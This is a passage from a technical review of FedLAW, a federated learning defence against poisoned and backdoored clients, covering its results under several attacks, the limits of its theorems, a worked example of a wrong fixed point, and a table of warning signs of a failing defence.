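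| Attack | FedLAW | Best rival defence | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 70.5% | 62.2% (Bulyan) | 51.2% |
| Reversed gradients | 70.3% | 66.0% (Bulyan) | 10.0% |
| Black square, random labels | 70.1% | 69.9% (geometric median) | 69.7% |
| Reversed gradients, then noise | 70.5% | 69.0% (Bulyan) | 58.4% |
| Small coordinated shifts | 41.6% | 43.1% (centred clipping with bucketing) | 44.7% |

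Bucketing averages small groups of updates before applying a rule.

In the last attack, LIE ("a little is enough"), the attackers send the average honest update shifted slightly in every coordinate. The last row shows that FedLAW's accuracy was almost 30 points lower under LIE than under the other attacks, and slightly lower than that of plain averaging. This contradicts Parsa and colleagues' argument that attackers whose gradients agree with the honest ones are too weak to do much damage.

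The black-square row is weak evidence about backdoors because it reports only accuracy on ordinary images. FedLAW identified every client that used this attack on CIFAR-10, but those clients trained on randomly labeled data, which gives them a high loss. A client with only a few poisoned photographs can have a normal loss and a gradient that mostly agrees with those of other clients.

FedLAW has no detector for individual examples, so it can't recognise such a client by its response to the attack or correct a server's marking. A server could apply the same idea to its defence set by letting the weights adapt to each candidate marking before comparing J. At the wrong fixed point in the set of five, marking the plane initially raises J from 2.67 to 3.42, so plain alternation rejects the change. After the weight step, J falls to 0.47, so the server would accept it. This method would still fail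 with the half-hidden frog, and neither paper tests it.

### What FedLAW's theorems guarantee

The main theorem limits how far the combined gradient can be from the honest average in one round. It assumes that

- the losses are smooth and the model's step size is small
- there are at least 2b + 2 clients, where b is the number of attackers
- honest clients' losses and gradients differ by bounded amounts
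- no attacker sends a gradient longer than the longest honest one, which the server can approximate by shortening long gradients
- the server finds the best possible weights for Φ

The bound grows quickly with the number of attackers. Let H be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest client's expected gradient and the honest average. For n clients, the bound is at least

(2√b + 2b/√(n − b)) · H

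With 80 attackers among 200 clients, the bound is 32 times H. The theorem guarantees a useful direction only if the honest average is longer than the bound, which is unlikely when clients differ as much as they did in the tests.

A second theorem, which covers the whole run, shows that the model converges only to a neighbourhood of a solution. This neighbourhood is larger when the combined gradient is more biased or noisy. The theorem assumes that the weight step size κ shrinks towards zero, but the published algorithm keeps κ constant.

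By the second theorem, the weights also settle at a critical point of Φ, roughly meaning that no small permitted change would improve them. But the proof sets the cap t to 1/s, so the server can choose only among groups of s equally weighted clients. Because no small change leads from one such group to another, every group counts as a critical point, even one that contains attackers.

The three-client example shows how FedLAW can get stuck on a wrong choice. Suppose C has already displaced A, so that the weights are 0, ½ and ½. The average gradient ĝ is now +0.1, which agrees with C's gradient and opposes A's. Recalculating 0.3 × agreement − loss gives −2.55 for A, −1.73 for B and −2.00 for C, so the server keeps B and C. The model then moves 0.03 further from the right answer each round, and the weights never change. (Three clients are too few for the main theorem, which needs at least four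 when there is one attacker.) FedLAW avoids this outcome in the example by starting with equal weights, so its result also depends on the starting point.

### Warning signs

Several measurable signs can reveal a failing defence when the attack success rate is unknown. In the table, "observed" signs appeared in an experiment, and "inferred" signs follow from the formulas and worked examples. None of them proves an attack, since rare honest data can also cause some of them.

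| Sign | Likely cause | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients whose models accept the labels marked as poisoned get more weight than others | The coefficients have stopped responding to the attack | Recompute the weights with coefficients of (−1, 1, −0.1) | Observed when DataDefense's updates stopped |
| The global model gives the attacker's label to more and more hand-checked poisoned examples | The backdoor is spreading through the global model | Compare with the last model known to be clean | Observed in the same test, but also early in runs that later recovered |
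| A client reports normal losses but its gradient opposes the average | Reversed gradients, or unusual honest data | Compare its gradient with one computed on trusted examples | Observed in FedLAW's tests |
| Client weights are still changing when the server is due to freeze them | Slow learning, or clients that report false losses | Keep updating until the weights are stable | Observed in FedLAW's test with false losses |
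| A few clients hold nearly all the weight | Only those clients have positive scores, or the cap is too high | Test their models on trusted and hand-checked poisoned examples | Inferred |
| Every client has a score of zero or less | Coefficients with the wrong signs, or a marking no better than chance | Keep the old model and inspect the coefficients and the marking | Inferred |
| Held-out trusted examples rank among those marked as poisoned | β is too high, or the global model has learned the backdoor | Check a random sample of the defence set by hand | Inferred |
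| The marking stops changing while the loss on examples marked clean rises | A detector that no longer learns, or a wrong fixed point | See whether the detector's parameters still change, then try other starting markings | Inferred |
| Different starting markings lead to different answers | More than one fixed point | Check by hand the examples on which the answers differ | Inferred |
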